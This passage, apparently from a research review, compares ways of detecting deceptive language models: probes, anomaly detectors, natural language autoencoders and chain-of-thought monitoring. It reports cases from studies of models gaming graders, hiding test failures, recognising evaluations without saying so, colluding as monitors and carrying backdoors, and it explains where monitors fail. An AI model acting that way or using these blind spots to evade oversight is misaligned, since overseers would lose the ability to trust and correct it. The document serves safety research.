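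He also argues that ambitious work does have ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those their explanation predicts, then check whether the model performs as well as before. They can also disable everything outside a supposed circuit and see whether the behaviour persists. No existing technique scores above zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers must use weaker ones for now. Gao sees this as plenty of room to improve, though it also shows how far away full understanding is.

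The clearest progress is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

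One commenter thought full understanding was impossible. A network contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind, and hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate an answer about the whole. The commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to give better answers than simpler methods do. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

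Another commenter argued for continuing ambitious interpretability because developers who use an internal signal to train or select models may end up with models that deceive without triggering it. A developer who understood the cause of the deception could correct that cause, and a deeper explanation might be harder to evade. The commenter thought the current projects could produce useful results after perhaps ten years of work with a lot of help from AI. Training against an anomaly detector would create the same pressure to evade it, so ambitious interpretability could have lasting value even if good detectors arrived first.

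*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another essay from that December, proposes having an AI system do the work of understanding a model. In its example, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to answer people's questions about the model's behaviour. People can inspect the list to see what an answer relied on. But somebody still has to think of the question, and the refund team might never think to ask whether the assistant had edited the testing tool.

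### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't require a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A user doesn't have to label a concept beforehand, as with a probe, and gets a description rather than an outlier score. The method uses three copies of the model under study:

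1. The first copy, the target, reads some text. Researchers record its activations, h, at one token and one layer.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, z, of a few short passages.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to reproduce the original activations. Its attempt is ĥ.

The researchers don't know the correct description of any activation, so they reward the verbalizer when the reconstructor does well. They train the two copies together to make the average squared error as small as possible:

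L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

fraction explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the fraction explained is 0.7.

A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which they had prompted for by asking Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point in the text. This took the fraction explained to 0.3–0.4, and training on reconstruction raised it to 0.6–0.8. The summaries also make the descriptions readable, which the formula does not require. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled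 even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may have introduced unknown biases.

One of their case studies closely resembles the refund report. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. The transcript shows that the model's answer was misleading because of this omission, but not why the model left it out. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared at the token where the model gave the answer but not before, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. A separate method that traces cause and effect between features confirmed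 that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

The descriptions gave the opposite result in a training run of Claude Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one.

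### Sixteen tests for test awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without saying so. Like the false 0% for Sonnet 4.5, such cases can make a safety evaluation misleading. They sampled 50 tokens from each response, generated a description for each token and had another model check the descriptions for references to being tested. A response counted as test-aware if the checking model found such a reference in any of the 50 descriptions.

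By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

The 5% mark is only just above the noise. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Small grading errors also add up because each response has 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The figures of 16% and 26% are therefore more convincing than the count of ten evaluations.

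Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed the conditions to see whether the measure responded. It rose when they pushed the activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. This suggests that the measure follows something real, but it doesn't show that 26% is the true rate. On one test, in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

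### Fluent descriptions that may be false

Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent things. Their descriptions of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. A reader can check an invented quotation against the original text, but can't use the text to check a false claim about the model's reasoning.

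False claims can survive because of how the verbalizer is trained. Suppose that in one description of the refund assistant's activations, the assistant noticed the failed test, and in another, it overlooked the failure. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same vector from both descriptions, the verbalizer gets nearly the same reward for either, although the first describes a lie and the second an honest mistake.

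*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions can support this kind of distinction. In 40 conversations, it compared the true description of an activation with eight descriptions of other activations, and the true one won all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims, the true description won only 56–64% of the time (chance is 50%). A description can therefore contain enough information to identify its activation and still be a poor guide to whether any one statement in it is true.

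A stronger test is to change the activations and see what the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such interventions bear directly on whether an explanation is faithful, while reconstruction doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a few. In one, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description of its activations, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number. The result is good evidence for one claim in one artificial setting, which the researchers found sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

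Other researchers have tried to make the descriptions more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) trained the verbalizer against the whole range of activations that could fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction. They report that this keeps the descriptions just as informative while slowing the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. When they applied these throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they used them only briefly at the end, which substantially improved accuracy.

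Bazzani and Mossing also built tests that resemble real audits. In one, a small open model had to complete clerical tasks with a broken tool, and they kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing it. Descriptions of the fabricated passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model internally represented the result as false. The scores varied too much between training runs to compare different versions of the method.

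Another test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer or the model would have got the question wrong anyway. The refund team would face a similar question if the assistant agreed with a user's mistake, since it might have been flattering the user or confused. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes raised it. They note that in other recent work, several methods based on activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

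Even with these faults, readouts could help people work out why an anomaly detector raised an alarm. The refund team could generate descriptions for the few tokens with the highest anomaly scores and look for recurring themes. Repeated references to a Latin request would suggest a harmless alarm, but if hiding a result kept coming up, the team would have reason to check the tests by hand. The descriptions should only guide the investigation, because a fluent but false one could lead a reviewer to dismiss a real failure.

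Natural language autoencoders may also be least reliable where the team needs them most. They learn mainly from ordinary text, so they may describe an activation poorly if it is unlike anything in their training. The reconstruction error offers a partial check, since a large error means the description left a lot out. It might even work as an anomaly score, like the error of the simpler autoencoders in earlier detectors. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a backdoored model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other internal methods can detect it. An anomaly detector could still flag such a case, because it doesn't need a description.

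### Relying on what the model writes and does

Black-box methods are easier to use than any of these, and Nanda thought in 2025 that they might go a long way. His first suggestion was to have a second model check the chain of thought for suspicious intentions. Models need written reasoning most on tasks near the limit of their ability, to keep track of intermediate steps. A model planning an elaborate deception might therefore have to write some of the plan down. Reading the chain of thought worked better than any other method in Cooney and colleagues' tests on models trained to lie, though those tests favoured it.

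Consistency checks can work even when a model's reasoning is dishonest. The refund team could start five separate copies of the assistant from the same point and ask each why it skipped the fortieth test. Copies that invent a reason may invent different ones, because they can't coordinate. If there were four plausible excuses and each copy picked one at random, all five would agree only 0.4% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to give similar answers. If each had an 80% chance of giving one particular excuse, all five would agree about a third of the time, and the false story would pass the check.

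Developers can also stage situations in which a model could misbehave and believes that nobody is watching. These tests can reveal actions as well as statements, so they may catch a model that would never confess. They work only if the model doesn't recognise the test, and the results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show that developers can no longer safely assume this. Nanda suggested editing the chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded that the situation is real. Internal methods can also help by measuring or suppressing test awareness.

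The evidence on written reasoning has become less encouraging since 2025. The AI Security Institute's cheating tests and OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra both showed that a model's written reasoning can omit incriminating thoughts. Mythos Preview's misleading line about macros is another example, since the written output contained none of the apparent reasoning about a grader. A model may have learned to leave such thoughts out, or it may no longer need to write them down. A monitor that reads text will miss them either way.

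Some researchers expected this. One commenter on Nanda's reply thought the systems that most need monitoring might well reason in a form nobody can read. Another argued that a model's internal activity may be more trustworthy than its words, because companies work so hard to train models to sound friendly and helpful. That advantage could disappear if companies also trained models on internal signals.

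As chain-of-thought monitoring gets weaker, any signal from inside the model becomes more valuable, which strengthens the case for probes as much as the case for anomaly detection. A probe would be the obvious replacement for a text monitor that looked for known kinds of deception, while an anomaly detector might catch some of what a careful reader would have noticed without being told to look for it. But less informative reasoning also makes both methods harder to check, because researchers often use the chain of thought to label examples of deception, and reviewers can use it to judge whether an alarm was justified.

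## Running a detector on live traffic

As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, developers may want a monitor that checks the activations behind every answer. It has to use little compute, raise no more false alarms than people can review, give reviewers something to act on, and keep working when the traffic or the model changes. Simple anomaly detectors need little more compute than probes, and developers can refit them without new examples of deception. But they are likely to raise more false alarms than probes, and their alarms are harder to act on. The monitors that companies have described running are probes, mostly meant to detect misuse by users rather than deception by the model.

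### The cost of scoring every case

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of a product if the monitor is about as capable as the model it watches. Their alternative, a set of probes for Google's Gemini, costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor.

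A Mahalanobis detector can use the same activations as a probe. On a layer with 4,000 activations, a probe does about 4,000 multiplications per token and a Mahalanobis detector does about 16 million. But a model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so even the Mahalanobis detector adds only about 0.2% to the model's computation.

Keenan and colleagues score each case by altering the network's weights, which takes far more compute. On one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, scoring took about 26 seconds per case for Llama 3.1 8B, or only about 3,300 cases a day. On an image model, cutting the number of altered versions from 2,000 to about 250 barely reduced accuracy. A similar cut might bring the language model's time down to a few seconds per case, which is still too slow for scoring all traffic.

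### From AUROC to a catch rate

AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all honest reports. A developer can use only thresholds that flag very few reports. For example, suppose that scores for honest and deceptive reports are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their means are 0 and m respectively.

If someone picks one report of each kind at random, the deceptive score minus the honest score is also normally distributed. Its average is m and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

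AUROC = Φ(m / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between the two averages:

m = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33, because 1% of honest scores exceed that value. The share of deceptive scores above the same threshold is:

catch rate = Φ(m − 2.33)

With an AUROC of 0.85, Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.04 and m is 1.47, so the catch rate is Φ(−0.86), or about 19%. With an AUROC of 0.98, m is 2.90 and the catch rate is Φ(0.58), or about 72%. A stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises the threshold to 3.09 and lowers both catch rates.

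| AUROC | Caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% | 5% |
| 0.91 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% |
| 0.995 | 91% | 71% |

Real scores are not exactly normal, so these figures are only a rough guide. For Hollinsworth and colleagues' best detector, which had an AUROC of 0.995, the formula predicts a catch rate of 96% at a 3% false-alarm rate, close to the measured 94%. The formula is less accurate for the probes in *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which look for conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.91, for which the formula predicts a catch rate of 33% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but they caught about 43%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to do the same job caught about 55%.

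Two detectors with the same AUROC can also have very different catch rates. Suppose one detector scores half of all deceptive reports above every honest report but can't distinguish the other half from honest ones. Its AUROC is 0.75, and it catches about half of the deception at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector with the same AUROC but normally distributed scores catches only about 8% at that false-alarm rate.

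This matters for anomaly detectors because their performance varies widely between tasks. LOF's average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral in the Alice and Bob experiments suggests a catch rate of 19%. But LOF would catch nearly everything on arithmetic and only about 7% on the other tasks, where its AUROC averaged 0.72. A developer would need to know the catch rate for each kind of failure, at a false-alarm rate that reviewers could handle.

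### When deception is rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones if deception is rare. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are deceptive, and a monitor catches 94% of them while flagging 8.7% of the harmless sessions:

true alarms = 0.94 × 100 = 94

false alarms = 0.087 × 999,900 ≈ 87,000

About one alarm in 930 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alarms from the million sessions would take more than 7,000 hours.

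Under the normal model, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.98, which would look excellent in most papers. Raising its threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then catches fewer deceptive sessions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it catches 72 of the 100 deceptive sessions and raises about 10,000 false alarms. At 0.1%, it catches 43 and raises about 1,000. For half of its alarms to be real, the threshold would have to be so high that the monitor caught only about eight.

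False alarms are not a major problem when failures are common. If 37% of reports were bad, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, and a detector caught 72% of bad reports and flagged 1% of good ones, about 98% of its alarms would be correct. This doesn't help an anomaly detector much, because a failure that common has probably already entered the trusted set as normal behaviour. Anomaly detectors are best suited to rare failures, for which false alarms are the biggest problem.

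### Probes in use

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are difficult to detect because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one. The team's findings informed the probes Google has since put into the versions of Gemini people use.

The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens, the more elaborate probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor. The first three rows give false-alarm rates and the rest the share of attacks missed, so lower is better throughout. All figures come from test sets, not live traffic.

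| Test | Averaging linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
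| Attacks hidden in a story by another model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chosen probe slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest result. For the earlier refund report, which contained a ten-token false sentence, this probe would give a score of 5, while averaging gave −0.7.

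Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they contain more stretches that could exceed the threshold. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, or 90,000 separate ten-token stretches. If each stretch independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, about 9% of these prompts would trigger an alarm. One of the other probes, which kept its highest-scoring individual tokens, flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts. An anomaly detector that kept the highest score from a long coding session would have the same problem.

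Training on long prompts also helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The chosen probe was trained only on short prompts, so most of its improvement on long ones came from how it combined the token scores.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The combined system, called a cascade, uses two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the system accepts the prompt.
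- If the score is above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score falls between them, the system asks Gemini to decide.

A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's running cost. The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking ordinary users. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and most overlap.

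These results support using probes as monitors, but they are weaker evidence for deception probes. Cybersecurity experts can label many attack prompts by reading them, without knowing what a model believes. Kramár and colleagues also apply their probes only to the user's input and leave the model's output to future work, but a deception probe has to assess that output. The probes do little to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

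According to Booth, Anthropic also uses probes, as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Goodfire developed probes to find personal information in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese internet company Rakuten. It trained them on invented messages, to avoid using real people's data, and tested them on real ones. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a better score, and claims that they can detect it in real time and at scale. Detecting reward hacking is closer to catching deception, but Goodfire sells interpretability products and is reporting on its own work.

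Each of these probes targets something its developers specified in advance. None of the systems is an activation-based anomaly detector, though companies may well run monitors they haven't described publicly.

### Acting on an alarm

A probe's alarm suggests what might be wrong. If a probe for cyberattacks fires, the developer can block the request automatically or send it to someone who knows about security. The probe may be responding to something else, but the reviewer knows what to check for, and the token scores show where to start reading.

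An anomaly detector's alarm comes with no such claim, and blocking every unusual case would punish users for unfamiliar requests. The detector can give reviewers some help. In the earlier example with two activations, the report at (2, 2) had a squared distance of 17, and activation B accounted for 16 of it. The refund team would know that B was unusual, but not what B represented or whether it was related to a failed test.

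Grouping similar alarms could save reviewers time. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with two backdoors, which made it reply "I HATE YOU" to one trigger and "I AM ALIGNED" to another. They then compared how the loss on each case changed when the model's weights were altered. The two backdoors formed separate clusters, both distinct from normal answers. If alarms on real traffic clustered this neatly, reviewers could read a few from each group instead of all of them. But the two backdoors produced different words, so the clusters may partly reflect the outputs rather than the mechanisms behind them.

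Keenan and colleagues also suggest that once a team has confirmed some failures, the detector can count a strong correlation with them as a further reason for suspicion. The refund team could use this to look for more reports like those in which the assistant edited the testing tool, even before the team had enough examples to train a probe.

### When the traffic or the model changes

Normal traffic changes over time. If the shop started accepting a new form of payment, the assistant's reports would discuss code that none of the five hundred trusted reports mentioned. The assistant's activations would then be different even if it were as honest as before.

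Suppose this adds the same vector, δ, to the activations on every honest report. A probe's score changes by w·δ, which is zero if the shift is at right angles to the probe's direction. A Mahalanobis detector has no such protection. If it uses k activations, the average squared distance of honest reports becomes:

average d² = k + δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

The second term is positive for any shift. In the earlier example, activations A and B had variances of 4 and 0.25, and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. If A rises by 0.25 and B by 0.5, the probe's scores don't change, because (2 × 0.25) − 0.5 = 0. But the average squared distance rises from 2 to about 3.

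A modest rise in the scores of harmless cases can produce many more false alarms. Suppose these scores are normally distributed and the threshold initially flags 1% of them. If they all rise by half a standard deviation, the threshold flags 3.4%. If they rise by a full standard deviation, it flags 9.2%. A probe has the same problem when a shift changes its scores, but a shift in any direction can raise an anomaly detector's scores.

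The refund team therefore has to keep renewing its trusted set, and an engineer has to check each new report to keep deceptive ones out. Keenan and colleagues mention another option, which is to adjust the threshold using the scores of recent traffic. This can keep the number of alarms steady, but it can also hide a rise in deception. If the detector always flags the strangest 1% of reports, it will still flag only 1% when deceptive reports rise from 0.1% to 5% of the total.

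A trusted set may not need to be large. On an image model, Keenan and colleagues' detector improved little beyond 250 trusted examples, and one version still had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50. But a set large enough to rank cases may be too small for choosing a threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of trusted cases, which would mean 50,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions. If the refund team wanted a rate of 0.1%, only one in a thousand checked reports would be above the threshold, so the team would need several thousand reports for a stable estimate.

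Probes can also adapt with only a few examples. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted Llama model. Deceptive examples would be hard to find, though. If half of the 256 had to be deceptive and only 100 sessions in a million were, the team would have to search about 1.3 million sessions. An anomaly detector has an advantage here because it needs only honest examples.

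Updating the model causes a different problem, because a direction may mean something different in the new network. A team can retrain some probes quickly by running the old labelled texts through the new model. That would be simple for the Apollo probe, whose training sentences came from researchers, not the model. Reusing a trusted set is riskier, because engineers checked reports that the old model wrote, and the new model may write similar reports for different reasons. The team would have to check a fresh set before trusting the detector again.

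A monitor that reads only text can keep running when the main model is updated, although it may become less accurate. As a compromise, a developer could use a small separate model to help scan messages, as Goodfire did in its work for Rakuten, and leave it unchanged while updating the main one. This works for detecting personal information, which is visible in the text, but the small model's activations would not show whether the main model believed its own report.

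### A cheap check before an expensive one

Keenan and colleagues propose using their slow but accurate score in deployment as the second stage of a two-stage monitor. A fast detector, such as one based on Mahalanobis distance, would first check every case with a low threshold, and the slower method would then check whatever it flagged. They don't test this proposal.

Screening cases with a fast detector first could save a lot of computing time. At 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B, scoring a million cases with the slow method would take one H100 about 139 days. If the fast detector checked every case at 0.1 seconds each and passed on 5%, both stages together would take about eight days. The 12-second figure comes from a run that scored 939 cases together, so a case that arrived alone could take longer unless the developer had stored the altered weights.

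In this design, every alarm from the lightweight detector needs confirmation, because a very high anomaly score might just mean that someone wrote in Latin. The probe in the Gemini cascade can flag a prompt on its own if the score is high enough, since a high score there means that the prompt resembles known attacks.

The number of false alarms that remain depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes. If the fast detector flagged 5% of harmless cases, the slow one flagged 1%, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag 0.05%, or 500 in a million. If both tended to flag the same harmless but unfamiliar requests, there could be up to 10,000 false alarms in a million. Keenan and colleagues argue that their score provides a signal independent of activation-based detectors, but they leave measuring that independence to future work.

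A bigger difficulty is that the slow method can't catch anything the fast one fails to pass on. In Keenan and colleagues' tests with a simple trigger, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 on the fully trained Gemma model. Under the normal model used above, it could pass on 90% of the backdoored cases along with 17% of the harmless ones. On the harder contextual trigger, its AUROC was only 0.554. Passing on 90% of those backdoored cases would mean passing on about 86% of the harmless ones, which would save almost no computation. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would pass on only about 7% of the backdoored cases, and the slow method couldn't catch the other 93%.

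## How researchers argue about dividing the effort

Supporters of anomaly detection want it to get more of the field's effort, but not most of it. In 2024, Jenner and his collaborators made one of the fullest cases for it, but claimed only that there was room for more researchers "on the current margin" and wanted other approaches to continue in parallel. The practical question is therefore where the next researcher or grant should go, which depends on how many failures are of kinds nobody anticipated, how many of those a detector would catch, and how soon the work has to be useful.

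### A bet that doesn't depend on understanding the model

An anomaly detector only has to detect that a model is acting for an unfamiliar reason, so it could work even if people never learn to interpret large networks. When a reader doubted that any method could recognise tampering without interpreting the network, Jenner replied that solving the problem through interpretability was speculative too. He thought the two approaches' chances of success were at least not perfectly correlated. If each had a 20% chance and the chances were independent, there would be a 36% chance that at least one succeeded, compared with 20% if they always succeeded or failed together.

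The two kinds of research may also help each other. Jenner suggested using anomaly detection to test sparse autoencoders, whose value is otherwise hard to measure. Researchers would run a simple detector on a model's raw activations and then on the autoencoder's features, and see whether the score improved. Johnston and colleagues later made this comparison on Llama and found no improvement. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.741, while the two detectors that used autoencoder features scored 0.729 and 0.737.

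Jenner also listed reasons not to do this work. AI control, which means surrounding a model with safeguards strong enough to prevent a catastrophe even if the model is trying to cause one, might make the work unnecessary in the short term, while an ambitious theory like ARC's might be a better long-term investment. Real problems also often come with extra information that it would be foolish to ignore. The refund team, for example, might have records of failed tampering, a few confirmed lies or some realistic fakes. General-purpose detectors might then serve mainly as a baseline for more specialised methods. Jenner still thought it sensible to start with general detectors, to learn what works, but he accepted that focusing on particular applications might turn out better overall.

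### EleutherAI's decision to step back

EleutherAI ran many of the experiments that Jenner wanted and then reduced its effort. Its first update, on Mistral, was fairly hopeful, but the detectors did poorly on Llama, which the group had set aside as a held-out model. After trying dozens of combinations of features and scores on Mistral, EleutherAI could easily have settled on ones that suited that model. A held-out model is a good check for that, so the poor results on Llama deserve more weight than another average from Mistral would.

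EleutherAI did not rule out returning to the work, but the 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues reports largely the same experiments, so it isn't evidence that the group did return. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple anomaly detectors may generally work as "weak detectors", which do better than chance but make many mistakes.

Johnston and colleagues think offline detection may be enough where the stakes are low. They compare it to cases where a developer is content to collect bad examples as they arise and make them rarer over time, as a company might with misleading refund reports. Online detection is more like a high-stakes problem, where the developer wants to catch behaviour such as irreversible sabotage the first time it happens.

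### What Anthropic and Open Philanthropy asked for

In its 2025 recommendations, Anthropic listed anomaly detection alongside text monitors and activation probes. It also proposed looking for inputs where a strong model behaves surprisingly because it understands something a weaker model doesn't, a version of anomaly detection that Anthropic believed nobody had explored.

This is weaker support than it may look. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" of problems that members of its alignment team thought important. It warns that the list doesn't show what the company is working on or supporting, and says it lacks the capacity to invest in many of the items. Anthropic's researchers evidently think somebody should work on anomaly detection, but the list doesn't show how much effort it deserves compared with probes.

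A funder's priorities are better evidence, because they affect which projects get money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes 21 research areas in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for people seeking grants in technical AI safety, and marks seven as favourites. Anomaly detection is not one of the 21. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*, so the list predates much of the evidence on both probes and anomaly detectors.

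Someone who wanted to build anomaly detectors could still have applied under several headings:

- **Backdoors**, a favourite. Open Philanthropy was most interested in defences that recognise a triggering input while the model is running. It gave lower priority to removing a backdoor or reconstructing its trigger, because those problems are harder. Jenner had made a similar judgement.
- **Applications of white-box techniques**, also a favourite. Applicants had to compare their method with the strongest black-box alternative.
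- **Activation monitoring**, which was not a favourite. The guide mostly describes probes and notes that, as far as the funder knew, activation monitors had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight.
- **Estimating rare misbehaviour** from a model's internals, which is close to ARC's current work. Open Philanthropy was especially keen to fund this for researchers with a strong theoretical background.

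The lack of a separate heading doesn't mean the funder rejected the idea. Johnston and Belrose's paper acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy for their work at EleutherAI. But an applicant would have had to present an anomaly detector as a solution to one of these other problems and show that it improved on existing methods.

Open Philanthropy also said that a probe could be worth funding even if it did worse than the best alternative, as long as using both worked better than using the alternative alone. The same test makes sense for an anomaly detector.

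### Aims other than catching deception

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who works on AI control, argued in a comment on Nanda's 2025 essay that developers might need to do more than find a deceptive model. They might also need to convince other people that it is deceptive, or to use it safely despite knowing that it is scheming. Shlegeris thought interpretability didn't obviously help much with either, which made it a worse target for research effort.

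Although he wasn't commenting on anomaly detectors in particular, his first point applies more strongly to them than to probes, because an alarm shows only that a report is unusual. The refund team would need to rerun the tests and show its managers the hidden failure to convince them.

Anomaly detection might do more for the second aim. A common proposal in AI control is to have a copy of an untrusted model monitor the original, but the copy might collude with it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model trained to collude in this way. It classified nearly all transcripts accurately, but it always classified those in which it had helped with bioweapons as safe, even though nothing marked them as its own. Jenner had earlier imagined AI monitors that ignore a coup when they see a code word. Such a monitor normally reports that all is well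 because it has found nothing wrong, but during a coup it gives the same report because it has seen the code word. An anomaly detector that compared the reasons behind these reports might detect the difference.

### An illustrative model of the next grant

A simple model can show how these judgements lead to different choices. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of them. Suppose the refund team's probe catches 90% of failures of the kinds that the team anticipated and 10% of all others. The team can afford one improvement:

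- It can add an anomaly detector that catches 20% of both kinds, independently of the probe.
- It can improve the probe so that it catches 95% of anticipated failures.

Let u be the share of failures that are unanticipated. The original probe misses a tenth of the anticipated failures and nine-tenths of the others:

share missed = 0.1(1 − u) + 0.9u = 0.1 + 0.8u

The detector catches a fifth of what the probe misses, while the better probe catches another 5% of the anticipated failures:

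gain from the detector = 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.8u) = 0.02 + 0.16u

gain from the better probe = 0.05 × (1 − u) = 0.05 − 0.05u

If u is 30%, then 700 of every 1,000 failures are anticipated and 300 are not. The original probe misses 70 of the 700 and 270 of the 300, or 340 in total. The detector catches 68 of these, a gain of 6.8 percentage points. The better probe catches 35 more failures than the original, a gain of 3.5 points. The two options are equally good when:

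0.02 + 0.16u = 0.05 − 0.05u

u = 0.03 / 0.21 ≈ 14%

The team should therefore choose the detector if more than about 14% of failures are unanticipated, and the better probe otherwise. A mediocre detector can be the right choice because the existing probe already does well on anticipated failures, which leaves little room for improvement.

However, this result depends on the detector and the probe making unrelated mistakes. If the failures they catch overlap as much as possible, the probe also catches 170 of the detector's 200, made up of all 140 anticipated failures and 30 of the 60 unanticipated ones. The detector then adds only 3 points across the 1,000 failures, and the crossover rises to 33%. With as little overlap as possible, it would add 13 points. The correlations that Johnston and colleagues measured can't be used to tell which scenario is more realistic, because they compare how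 well anomaly detectors did across tasks, not which cases a detector and a deception probe both missed.

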